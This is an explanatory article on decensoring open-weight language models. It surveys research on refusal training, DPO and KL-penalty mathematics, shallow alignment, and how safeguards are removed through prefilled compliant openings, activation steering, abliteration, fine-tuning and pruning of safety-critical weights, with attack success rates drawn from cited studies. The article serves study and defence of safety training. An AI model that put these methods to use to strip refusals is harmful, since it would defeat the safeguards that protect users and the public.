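# Removing refusals and censorship from open-weight language models

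## Refusals, censorship and open weights

Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight language model. Examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. Before release, developers usually train such models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making explosives. Some developers in China also train theirs to avoid subjects the government treats as sensitive, or to give slanted answers about them. Decensoring means changing a model, or the numbers it computes while it runs, so that it stops refusing or slanting its answers. Hobbyists, companies and researchers all do it, and it usually takes far less effort than the original training.

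### How a model comes to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token:

P(token i) = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score of j) over all tokens j

The software around the model picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is finished. As an invented example, suppose the model can open its answer with only two tokens, "Sorry" with a score of 1 and "Sure" with a score of 2. Their probabilities are then 27% and 73%. If training changes the scores to 4 and 1, the probabilities become 95% and 5%. The model now opens with "Sorry" nearly every time, but "Sure" is still possible because the softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. A token's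 probability can still be so small that it never appears in practice.

A single refusal is therefore one sample from a distribution of possible responses. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026), people often mistake one sample, produced under one software setting, for everything the model has learned.

The scores come from training, which has three main stages. Pretraining runs the model on a very large body of text and adjusts its weights to give higher probability to the token that came next. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), early pretrained models had no explicit interface for following instructions. A user who typed a question might get an answer or further questions in the same style.

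In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example requests with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. Preference training then compares two or more answers to the same request and makes the preferred answer more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this using a reward signal based on human rankings, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of answers. Models can learn to refuse at both stages, from example responses that decline a request and from comparisons in which the preferred answer is a refusal.

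The recipe became widely known through *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on demonstrations written by hired labelers, then trained it further on the labelers' rankings of its outputs. Human evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The smaller model did better because the later training had changed which of its possible answers it gave, not because it had more knowledge than the larger one.

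A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes on the way to the next-token scores, vary from prompt to prompt. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard description of these computations in a transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models. Each token starts as a vector. Every layer adds to that vector the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network that processes each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into next-token scores.

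Each layer of a language model adds its output to the residual stream, and someone running the model can add a vector there too. Arditi and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 7B to list three benefits of yoga for physical health, and its answer included better flexibility and less back pain. They then took the difference between the model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and added this fixed vector to the residual stream. When they asked the same question again, with the weights unchanged, the output was a refusal on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

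### Three things that users call censorship

People who complain that a model is censored may have run into a refusal on safety grounds, political censorship trained into the model, or a filter that a company runs around it.

Safety refusals and political censorship both come from training, and they are easier to tell apart by comparing models than by looking at the topic of a request. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) calls censorship "global" when DeepSeek-R1 and other developers' models all refuse a request, and "local" when only R1 withholds or distorts an answer that the others give. When the paper's researchers examined an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects, they found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them, because many asked for something harmful and merely had a Chinese setting. Political censorship can also take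 the form of a fluent paragraph of official doctrine instead of a refusal, and a reader who does not know the subject may not notice it.

Filters are software separate from the model. The technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's own filter, which compares each user query with a list of keywords. If a keyword matches, the filter sends the exchange to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven written standards, and V3's assessment determines whether the system retracts the exchange. Most of the standards concern ordinary safety issues such as crime, self-harm and privacy, but one requires responses to comply with local policies, laws and regulations. A single filter can therefore enforce both safety rules and political ones.

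DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the filter on 1,120 questions that its staff wrote, half in Chinese and half in English, covering 28 risk categories. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the answers. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions and rejected 5.6%. With the filter, unsafe answers fell to 8.5% and rejections rose to 27.3%. So on this test, most of the rejections that a user of the official service would have seen came from the filter. The share in everyday use is surely different, because these questions were written to be risky. DeepSeek was also evaluating its own product, though it had no obvious reason to make the unfiltered model look worse than it was.

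Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues examined the same layer from the outside in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a study for the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. They tested five chat services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. They wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese information controls, prepared each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and ran all 240 versions five times on every service in March 2025. They also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the companies' servers to compare what a server sent with what the page displayed.

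All five services blocked some questions on arrival and cut off some answers during or after generation. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also stopped some exchanges after a web search had returned its results. Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 versions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. On every service except Baidu-Chat, a question blocked on arrival once was blocked on arrival all five times. Blocks on answers were less consistent because they depended on what the model wrote, and only 29 of 349 affected queries had their answers blocked in every run.

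In the clearest case, a user asked Qwen who leads China. The model answered correctly, and the server sent the complete answer, which named Xi Jinping. Other software withdrew the answer, and the page showed the user a warning about inappropriate content.

Ablove and colleagues also found trained censorship, but they treat it as outside the scope of their study and report it only as anecdote. When asked why the foreign minister Qin Gang had lost his post, Qwen described a routine rotation of officials in one run out of five. In the other four, it cited the official account and reports of an affair. Outright trained refusals were also inconsistent, appearing in about three runs out of five for the questions that produced them. Chinese rules for generative AI services forbid several kinds of political content, and Ablove and colleagues argue convincingly that companies use filters because trained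 refusals are too unreliable to ensure compliance. Their figures cover one week in 2025 and questions chosen to provoke blocking, and the companies have updated their services since.

A download contains the model's weights but not the keyword list, the call to a second model or the code that replaces an answer with a warning, all of which run on the company's servers. Ablove and colleagues note that the blocking they measured is absent from the open-source equivalents of the hosted models. DeepSeek recommends that anyone who offers R1 as a service build a similar control system, which would be unnecessary if the filter came with the model. The download also omits the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company places before each conversation, so whoever runs the model can write a new one or use none.

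Trained behaviour stays with the weights when a model is downloaded. Naseh and colleagues found R1's political censorship in copies running on private hardware, and Lin describes the censorship as partly in the weights and partly in the filters around them. Someone who moves from DeepSeek's website to a local copy will therefore see fewer refusals without altering the model, and may conclude that it is uncensored. The remaining censorship is in the weights, and removing it requires intervening on the model itself.

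### Prompts, steering and changes to the weights

A user can try to get past a trained refusal by rewording the request, for example as a scene in a film script. This changes only the input, so it works on both hosted and downloaded models, but it may fail on the next request and the user has to repeat it in every conversation.

Steering changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights untouched, as in the yoga experiment. It requires access to the model's internal computation, which users have with a downloaded model but not through a company's chat page. When the user switches the steering off, the original behaviour returns.

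A change to the weights is permanent and produces a new file that anyone can copy and run without knowing how it was made. The two main methods are fine-tuning, which trains the finished model further on a comparatively small set of new data, and abliteration, which edits the weights directly, without training, so that the model can no longer produce the activation pattern that leads to refusal. Arditi and colleagues show that one form of their steering is exactly equivalent to a weight edit of this kind, but only the weight edit is saved in the model file.

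Fine-tuning was the first method, used for the early "uncensored" releases that began to spread in 2023. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, developers took a set of training conversations, deleted the refusals and the answers they considered biased, and trained on the rest. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in activation space largely controls refusal across 13 chat models, which led to abliteration. Abliteration required some knowledge of a transformer's internals until November 2025, when, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a new tool reduced the work to one command. The firm's count of newly modified models on the main hosting site rose from about 89 a month to about 338, but it relied on an automated classifier whose accuracy nobody checked by hand.

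### What "easy" could mean

This history suggests that preference training makes a model favour some answers over others without erasing the answers it disfavours. If so, removing a refusal means changing which answers the model favours, without having to teach it anything new. If training does erase the disfavoured answers, a decensored model should be ignorant or incoherent on exactly the subjects it used to refuse.

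Some early support came from small models trained on artificial tasks. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports that fine-tuning often adds only a "wrapper", a localized change on top of an ability the model already has. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, pruning just 5 to 15 neurons restored some performance on the original task and reduced performance on the new one. Counting tokens in an artificial sequence is very different from refusing to explain a nerve agent, so the result makes the claim plausible for large chat models but doesn't establish it.

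Lin objects to a stronger version of the idea, that training adds a detachable filter to a neutral core. Fine-tuning and RLHF update the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and the base model was never neutral, because its training text had its own omissions and leanings. Both points are sound, and they give reason to doubt that anyone can remove the refusals without changing anything else. They do not refute the weaker claim, since an answer can survive in weights that training has changed throughout. However, removing refusals can only bring back what a model once learned, so if developers kept some body of knowledge out of the pretraining text, there may be little to recover.

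People who say that decensoring is easier than it looks can mean that it is cheap, that it is complete, or that it does not harm the model. These are separate claims, and people often present good evidence for one as if it supported all three.

The time and equipment needed to remove refusals are the least disputed points. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 NPR report published by WXXI News, says that the automated process can take as little as a few minutes and quotes the head of an AI security company as saying that a laptop costing about $400 is enough. The resulting model may still refuse some requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals over safety, tasks beyond the model's abilities and requests too vague to answer. Each set had its own direction in activation space, and several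 components of refusal remained after the researchers ablated a direction.

Abliteration can harm a model even on tasks where the model never refused. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had original and abliterated models predict whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused, but abliteration still changed the decisions. The abliterated Gemma model expressed less confidence than the original, and the abliterated Qwen model expressed more. The paper is a draft by one independent researcher and covers one kind of task, so it cannot show how large such side effects usually are. It does show that a model can stop refusing and stay fluent but still behave differently in ways that a test of refusals would miss.

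## What preference training does to the answers it disfavours

If preference training met its mathematical objective perfectly, the model could still give every answer it could give before, and only the probabilities would change. This is the main theoretical reason to expect refusals to be reversible. The best evidence on whether real training comes close to this ideal, and on how much work a reversal takes, comes from comparisons of models before and after training.

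### The objective

In RLHF, a separate reward model scores each answer. If the score were all that counted, the best policy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that even a perfect reward would not prevent it. They add that earlier work on translation, summarisation and story generation had run into milder forms of it, in which the text became less fluent and less varied.

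Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training began. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

where the KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is

KL(P, Q) = sum over all answers of P(answer) × log[P(answer) / Q(answer)]

The divergence is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. The number β sets how strongly the divergence is penalised, so a larger β keeps the new model closer to the reference for the same reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model among the kinds of answers that the reward model can score accurately, and it preserves variety in the model's answers.

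### The distribution that maximises it

The best possible distribution has a simple form. Take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(reward / β), and divide by whatever total makes the results add up to one:

P\*(answer) = P_ref(answer) × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the total, the sum of P_ref(answer) × exp(reward / β) over all answers to that prompt.

The proof takes a few lines. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

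reward = β log[P\*(answer) / P_ref(answer)] + β log Z

Now put this expression in place of the reward in the objective. The terms containing P_ref cancel, and for any candidate distribution P the objective becomes

β log Z − β × KL(P, P\*)

Z doesn't depend on P, so the only way to raise this quantity is to shrink the KL divergence between P and P\*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at P = P\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that it is mathematically the argument that justifies variational inference, a standard method for approximating probability distributions.

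Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(reward / β) as the evidence, and P\* as the posterior. If the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, then P\* is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. On this reading, preference training is closer to updating a belief about which answer to give than to learning a new set of answers. Any answer the reference model could give keeps some probability in P\* unless exp(reward / β) is zero for that answer.

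### How DPO reaches the same target

DPO has no separate reward model, but Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the same objective. They start from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, under which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

They then replace each reward with the rearranged expression above. The awkward part is β log Z, because nobody can sum over every possible answer. But Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference. What remains involves only the probabilities that the new model and the reference model give to the two answers, and a computer can calculate those directly. The resulting loss for one pair is

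−log σ(β log[P(preferred) / P_ref(preferred)] − β log[P(dispreferred) / P_ref(dispreferred)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Lowering the loss raises the preferred answer relative to the dispreferred one, with both measured against the reference. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round have the most influence on each update, and the influence of a pair fades as the model learns it.

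Cancelling the effect of preference training would restore the reference model, which may itself refuse harmful requests. Rafailov and colleagues normally use the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference, not the raw base model. When no such model is available, they make one by training on the preferred answers in the data. In a safety dataset, the preferred answers to harmful requests are refusals, so a reference model made this way may already refuse most of those requests.

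### A worked example

For simplicity, suppose the reference is a base model with only three possible answers to a request. It gives one compliant answer 50% of the time, another 30% of the time, and a refusal 20% of the time. Preference training then gives the refusal a reward 7β higher than that of either compliant answer. Only this gap matters, because adding the same amount to all three rewards would change nothing, as Rafailov and colleagues show.

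The refusal's weight is 0.2 × exp(7), or about 219.3, and the compliant answers keep their weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Dividing each by the total of about 220.1 gives the probabilities after training:

| Answer | Reference model | Refusal favoured by 7β | Advantage cancelled | Refusal disfavoured by 3β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant answer A | 50% | 0.23% | 50% | 61.7% |
| Compliant answer B | 30% | 0.14% | 30% | 37.0% |
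| Refusal | 20% | 99.6% | 20% | 1.2% |

The trained model complies about once in 275 attempts, so a user who tried it a few dozen times would probably conclude that it could not answer. Training has lowered the probabilities of both compliant answers by the same factor, so when the model does comply, it still favours A over B by 5 to 3. Removing the 7β advantage restores the original probabilities exactly.

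The ideal model doesn't refuse every time, even though refusing earns a higher reward. Raising its refusal rate from 99.6% to 100% would add about 0.025β to the expected reward but about 0.029β to the penalty. For any finite reward, the ideal model keeps some probability on every answer the reference model could give.

The last column of the table shows the effect of pushing past cancellation. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, study this family of distributions with an adjustable preference strength. Zero gives the original distribution, positive strengths favour answers people like, and negative strengths favour answers they dislike. The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on human-written answers at five strengths, and the models became worse at predicting unseen human answers as the strength moved away from zero in either direction.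 They studied how human-like the answers are rather than refusal, but the mathematics is the same. A model pushed until it never refuses is a new distortion of the reference model, which refused one time in five in the example.

Much real safety training, if it reached its target, would also suppress compliance more strongly than this example does. With β at 0.1, a gap of 7β is a reward difference of 0.7, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means that people prefer the refusal only 67% of the time. If they preferred it 99% of the time, the gap would be about 46β and the ideal model would comply about once in 23 quintillion attempts. The 5 to 3 ratio would remain, but compliant answers would be too rare for anyone to observe it by sampling. If every person always preferred the refusal, no finite gap would fit their choices, and the probability of the compliant answers would keep falling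 towards zero as long as training continued.

### What DPO changed inside a small model

The formula concerns only the probabilities of answers, not the weights that produce them, so a network could in principle reach the same probabilities either by destroying whatever produced the disfavoured text or by leaving it in place and avoiding it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) investigated which of these happened in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using toxic language as the behaviour to suppress. They studied GPT2-medium, a small 24-layer model that predates chat assistants.

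Lee and colleagues began by finding out where the toxic language came from. In each layer of GPT2-medium, the small network that processes each position has 4,096 units. Each unit has a key vector, which determines how strongly it responds to the current residual stream, and a value vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to that response. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations for 561,808 online comments labelled for toxicity, and it reached 94% accuracy. They then searched the model for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the classifier's vector, and found that several of them raised the scores of swear words and insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the activations at the last layer made the output less toxic, which confirmed that these directions affected what the model wrote.

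The DPO training set contained 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia, one ordinary and one toxic in each pair. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector, scored the model's output on 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text. The score fell from 0.453 before training to 0.208 after. The model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity (lower is better) rising from 21.7 to 23.3.

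Lee and colleagues found that preference training barely changed the model's weights. Every parameter, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means the same direction. But the model used the toxic vectors less often. Tiny shifts across many units in earlier layers added up to a consistent offset in the residual stream, which moved the stream away from the region where the toxic units activate. Most of the individual shifts pointed the opposite way from the offset, because an inactive unit in this model has a slightly negative output instead of zero, which reverses the sign of whatever it adds.

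If the toxic units were intact but inactive, making them easier to trigger should bring the toxicity back. Lee and colleagues tested this by scaling up the key vectors of just seven units. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, almost exactly its original value, and perplexity stayed at 23.3.

This result is often cited, but a later paper weakens part of it. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, a 2024 neuron-level analysis of several models, measured how much of the drop in toxicity comes from lower activations in toxic units. Setting the toxic units in each pre-DPO model to their post-DPO activations produced between 2.5% and 24% of the total reduction, depending on the model, so most of the effect came from other parts of the network.

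That finding also makes the reversal harder to interpret. Amplifying units that promote insults could make many models more toxic, whether or not DPO had changed them. The return to 0.458 therefore shows that the mechanisms for producing toxic text were still present and easy to activate, but not that the edit undid what DPO had done. Their survival is what matters for decensoring, and the nearly unchanged weights support it independently.

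Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the changes small and spread out. They contrast their result with earlier work on artificial tasks, where fine-tuning without such a penalty produced a localized "wrapper". This explanation is plausible but untested. The penalty acts on the model's output probabilities and only indirectly on its weights, and a short training run would also leave the weights near their starting values.

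### What safety fine-tuning changes in the weights

GPT2-medium never refused anything, so the toxicity study is only indirect evidence about refusal. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied refusal more directly in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, using an artificial version of the problem. They reasoned that a request usually combines a task with something to perform it on, and that neither part is unsafe by itself. Designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both safe, but designing a bomb is not. They trained small transformers to apply coded operations to strings from an invented grammar, and then to output a "null" token, representing a refusal, when the operation and the string formed an unsafe combination.

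One study compared supervised fine-tuning on safe responses, DPO, and a form of unlearning that directly penalises the unsafe response. With all three methods, activations for safe and unsafe inputs separated into two clusters, most clearly in the later layers. The clusters were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning. The unsafe cluster also came to vary mostly along one direction, which accounted for about 62% of its total spread by the study's measure, compared with 12% for the safe cluster.

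To find the cause, Jain and colleagues subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights after it. The difference was small. Its output lay mostly in directions the original layer hardly used, so it added something the layer had not been computing. It strongly affected unsafe inputs and had almost no effect on safe ones. The larger the multiple of this difference they added to the original weights, the further apart the clusters moved. Adding more than the full difference made the supervised model more resistant to attacks without hurting its performance on safe inputs.

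The change from training looks a lot like an addition to an intact model, even for the method called unlearning. The researchers checked parts of the analysis on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions in ordinary language, and found similar clusters and a similar relationship between the original weights and the change in weights. However, the Llama comparison isolates the effect of safety training less well, because it compares Meta's pretrained models with their chat versions, and safety training was only part of what Meta did to produce the chat versions.

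Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) make the broadest version of this claim in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*. They argue that reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses the capabilities it already has, so safety training makes harmful output less likely without removing the ability to produce it. They base this on an analogy with 2025 studies of training for reasoning. The toxicity and safety fine-tuning studies are stronger evidence than that analogy because they compared models before and after the relevant kind of training.

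### Where the argument stops

Real training may not reach the optimum. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be unable to produce P\* with any setting of its weights, in which case training can at best get close. Training also runs for a limited time. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading as a description of where training converges, but notes that explicit KL penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. If so, disfavoured answers may survive in many models mainly because developers stopped training early, and the formula would explain less of their survival than is usually assumed.

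Stopping training early also leaves some preferences better learned than others. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) used DPO to teach Llama-2-7B to agree or disagree with statements expressing particular traits and beliefs. The model learned faster when its internal representations of the statements to accept and the statements to reject were further apart. When it was trained on two behaviours at once, it could learn the more clearly separated one faster. A real model's refusals therefore probably vary in their distance from the reference, unlike in the example, which uses a single figure of 7β.

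Supervised fine-tuning is a bigger gap in the argument. Models learn many of their refusals at that stage, and the usual objective there has no KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues describe it as minimising the divergence from the training examples. If every example of a certain kind of request came with a refusal, a model that met this objective perfectly would always refuse such requests, regardless of how often the base model complied. Any compliant answers that survive do so because training was brief or the network changed little. Jain and colleagues found small changes after supervised safety training, so it is reasonable to expect some compliant answers to survive, although the objective does not guarantee it.

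Reversing the effect by subtracting 7β is easy on paper, but in practice someone has to find a change to the weights that does this across thousands of different requests. Two networks with identical output probabilities could differ greatly in how hard that change is to find. The way developers train a model can also affect the difficulty. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, used preference optimisation to spread refusal over more of the network, which made it harder to remove by deleting selected neurons.

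Separate evidence suggests that reversal can be fast. Im and Li took their DPO-trained models, swapped the preferred and dispreferred labels, and trained again. For both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the trained models learned the reversed preferences markedly faster than the original base models did. They argue that DPO had pushed the internal representations of the two kinds of statement further apart, which made it easier to learn any rule that depended on the distinction, including the opposite one. On a public dataset of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers, the early steps of reversed training undid most of the original training. Most of these experiments involved yes-or-no answers about personality and belief, so they don't show how much training it would take to remove refusals from a modern chat model. That depends on features the formula leaves out, such as how much of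 the safety training affects only the first few words of an answer.

The formula also limits which answers can be recovered. It multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so no finite reward can bring back an answer to which the reference gives zero probability, as Yuan and colleagues state formally. The same would hold for an answer that training had banned outright. Korbak and colleagues describe such a ban, on curse words, which sets the probability of every text containing one to zero and leaves the other texts in their old proportions.

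Language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit is a matter of degree. An answer with one chance in a billion needs a reward advantage of about 21β to become as likely as all the alternatives combined. Only someone who knows which answer to reward could supply that advantage, and they would have little need of the model. Removing a refusal makes all the compliant answers more likely, correct and incorrect, without changing their proportions relative to one another. A model that never learned how to carry out a dangerous procedure will therefore stop refusing and give a fluent wrong answer.

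## Why small changes can undo safety training

A small change to a model is often enough to restore the compliant answers that safety training suppressed. Safety training can leave those answers in the model, but that alone doesn't explain why they are easy to restore, since doing so could still require a coordinated change across most of the network. Researchers have offered three main explanations: safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, refusal depends on a small part of the weights, and further training tends to return a model to what it learned in pretraining. Experiments support all three, but less strongly than the headline claims suggest.

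### The first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a 2024 paper, Qi, Panda and colleagues compared chat models with the base models they came from, one token at a time. They gave both models the same harmful request and the same opening portion of a harmful answer, and each model computed its probabilities for the next token. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities measures how much the later training changed the model at that position:

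D(t) = KL(chat model's next-token probabilities, base model's next-token probabilities), given the request and the first t − 1 tokens of the answer

The divergence was large for the first few tokens and then fell quickly. Qi and colleagues call this shallow alignment. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence on harmful requests fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later.

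Safety training can make a model refuse by changing only the opening of its answer, because base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. Qi and colleagues found this by starting a base model's answer with the first words of a refusal. Models also tend to continue a compliant opening, and anyone running a downloaded model can write one. Bach and colleagues found that starting the response with four compliant tokens produced harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 47.5% of the time.

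A change to the weights can have the same effect without anyone writing the opening. Suppose again that a model can open only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and that "Sorry" has a 99% chance. Swapping the two probabilities requires a shift of about 9.2 in the difference between their scores. If the rest of the answer follows from the opening, the hundreds of later positions need no change.

Qi and colleagues tried to make safety training affect more of the answer. They wrote examples in which an answer to a harmful request starts out compliant and then turns into a refusal, and trained the model to produce the refusal part. This taught it to recover after a bad start. The model then differed from the base model further into its answers, and several common attacks worked less often.

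Bach and colleagues retested this method on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The success rate of attacks that supply the opening fell from 23.0% to 0.8%. They also fine-tuned both models on ordinary instructions with no harmful examples. Afterward, the original model scored 21.4 on a harmfulness measure, where lower is safer, and the more deeply trained one scored 4.4. This second result matters more for decensoring because fine-tuning changes the weights.

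### Why training might concentrate there

Training on refusals covers every token of the refusal, so it isn't obvious why the opening should change most. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that the later tokens leave the model little to learn. In ordinary supervised training, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to

1 − P(correct token)

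If the base model gives "Sorry" a 2% chance as the first word, the push is 0.98. After "Sorry", the model might give the next word of the refusal a 99% chance, so the push is only 0.01. Training therefore mostly makes the model more likely to start a refusal.

Lyu and colleagues call the underlying tendency autoregressive consistency. A base model has this property if, for any small number ε, there is a position in the answer after which it always gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε. Under this assumption, they prove that each later position contributes at most an amount proportional to √ε to the training update, in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They also show that these contributions stay small over a limited number of sufficiently small training steps, so the model's predictions at later positions stay close to the base model's.

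Real models satisfy the assumption only loosely. On 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B became much more confident after the first few tokens, but their average probability for the next token levelled off at around 0.5. At that level the push is still half its maximum, and the theorem's bound restricts very little. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements support only a weaker version of the idea, but point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many words could express the same thing. That is a reasonable defence, since learning to prefer one wording of a refusal over another teaches a model little about when to refuse.

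Bach and colleagues give a different cause for the same pattern. They argue that later tokens depend on longer stretches of context, which dilutes the training signal, while the parameters that affect early tokens also receive signals from everything that follows. They define a measure of the signal at each position, but their main evidence comes from the outputs of finished models. Their argument also fits poorly with pretraining, which uses the same kind of objective on long texts. If the signal always faded with position, models should struggle to predict the later parts of those texts, but they learn to predict them very well.

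To find where safety training was incomplete, Bach and colleagues counted "base-favored tokens", which have a higher probability under the base model than under the chat model. In harmful contexts they counted about 45 such tokens at the start of an answer and 35 later on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. This is weak evidence of incomplete training. Probabilities add up to one, so whenever two models' probabilities differ, some tokens will be more likely under each model than under the other. The count also falls in later positions, where training is supposed to be least complete. Finally, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because it used the base model of Llama 3.1 and the chat model of Llama 3.

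Their intervention is more convincing. At each step of generation, they lowered the score of every token that the base model favored more than the chat model did, in proportion to the difference. This cut the success rate of the four-token attack from 47.5% to 0.2%, while eight of nine scores on other benchmarks moved by less than 1.5 points. An ordinary chat model must therefore still differ from its base model in a useful way later in the answer, but the difference is too weak to stop a harmful answer that has already begun.

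### Why deeper training is still incomplete

A model trained to recover from a harmful opening could still fail if the harmful text came later. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a short piece of a harmful answer at a random point in a refusal and letting the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time, even when the inserted piece was only 10 tokens long.

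They then gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further training: on ordinary refusals, on recovery from a harmful opening (as Qi and colleagues had done), and on recovery from harmful text placed anywhere in a refusal. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded as the harmful text grew from 25 to 100 tokens.

| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text inside a refusal |
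|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% to 84.3% | 76.6% to 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 3.8% to 20.9% | 18.4% to 34.3% |
| Recovery from harmful text anywhere | 6.5% to 21.2% | 2.7% to 5.9% |

Deeper training therefore helped a great deal even against an attack it had not prepared the model for, but it left a substantial gap in protection. Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth alone is not enough and that a model should learn to abandon a harmful answer at any point. Their own method has a similar limitation, because each kind of training worked best against the attack it resembled. On Gemma-2-9b-it, attacks using harmful openings succeeded 13.8% to 29.2% of the time after training on harmful text anywhere in the answer, compared with 7.1% to 22.6% after training on openings alone.

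These attacks don't change the weights, so they can't fully explain decensoring. Even a model that has learned to refuse at any point in an answer could stop refusing if someone edited the weights it uses to recognise harmful requests.

### A small share of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues looked for safety-critical weights in the chat versions of Llama-2. They measured the size of the safety-critical part by counting individual parameters and, separately, by counting the independent components of each weight matrix.

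To count the safety-critical parameters, they estimated how much each weight mattered to the model's refusals and, separately, to its answers on ordinary tasks. They then selected the weights that ranked high for safety but not for ordinary tasks, which made up about 3% of the parameters. Many weights matter for both, so deleting all the top-ranked safety weights would have damaged the model in general.

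The other measure uses rank. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple components, each of which responds to one direction in the input and writes to one direction in the output. The rank is the smallest number of components needed. Wei and colleagues looked for components that mattered for safety but had little effect on ordinary outputs, and these made up about 2.5% of the total rank. That would be about 100 components in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has a rank of at most 4,096.

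The two percentages measure the size of an edit in different ways. Removing 3% of the parameters sets those entries to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In a model with 7 billion parameters, that is still about 210 million entries. Removing a single component can change every entry in a matrix by a small amount, but it affects only one direction of the matrix's input and one of its output.

Removing either set of weights made the models much less safe but only slightly worse at ordinary tasks. The loss was small partly because Wei and colleagues avoided weights that mattered for those tasks. But such a separate set might not have existed, and removing it might not have been enough to break refusal. Later work on the refusal direction pointed to a similarly small target in a model's activations rather than its weights.

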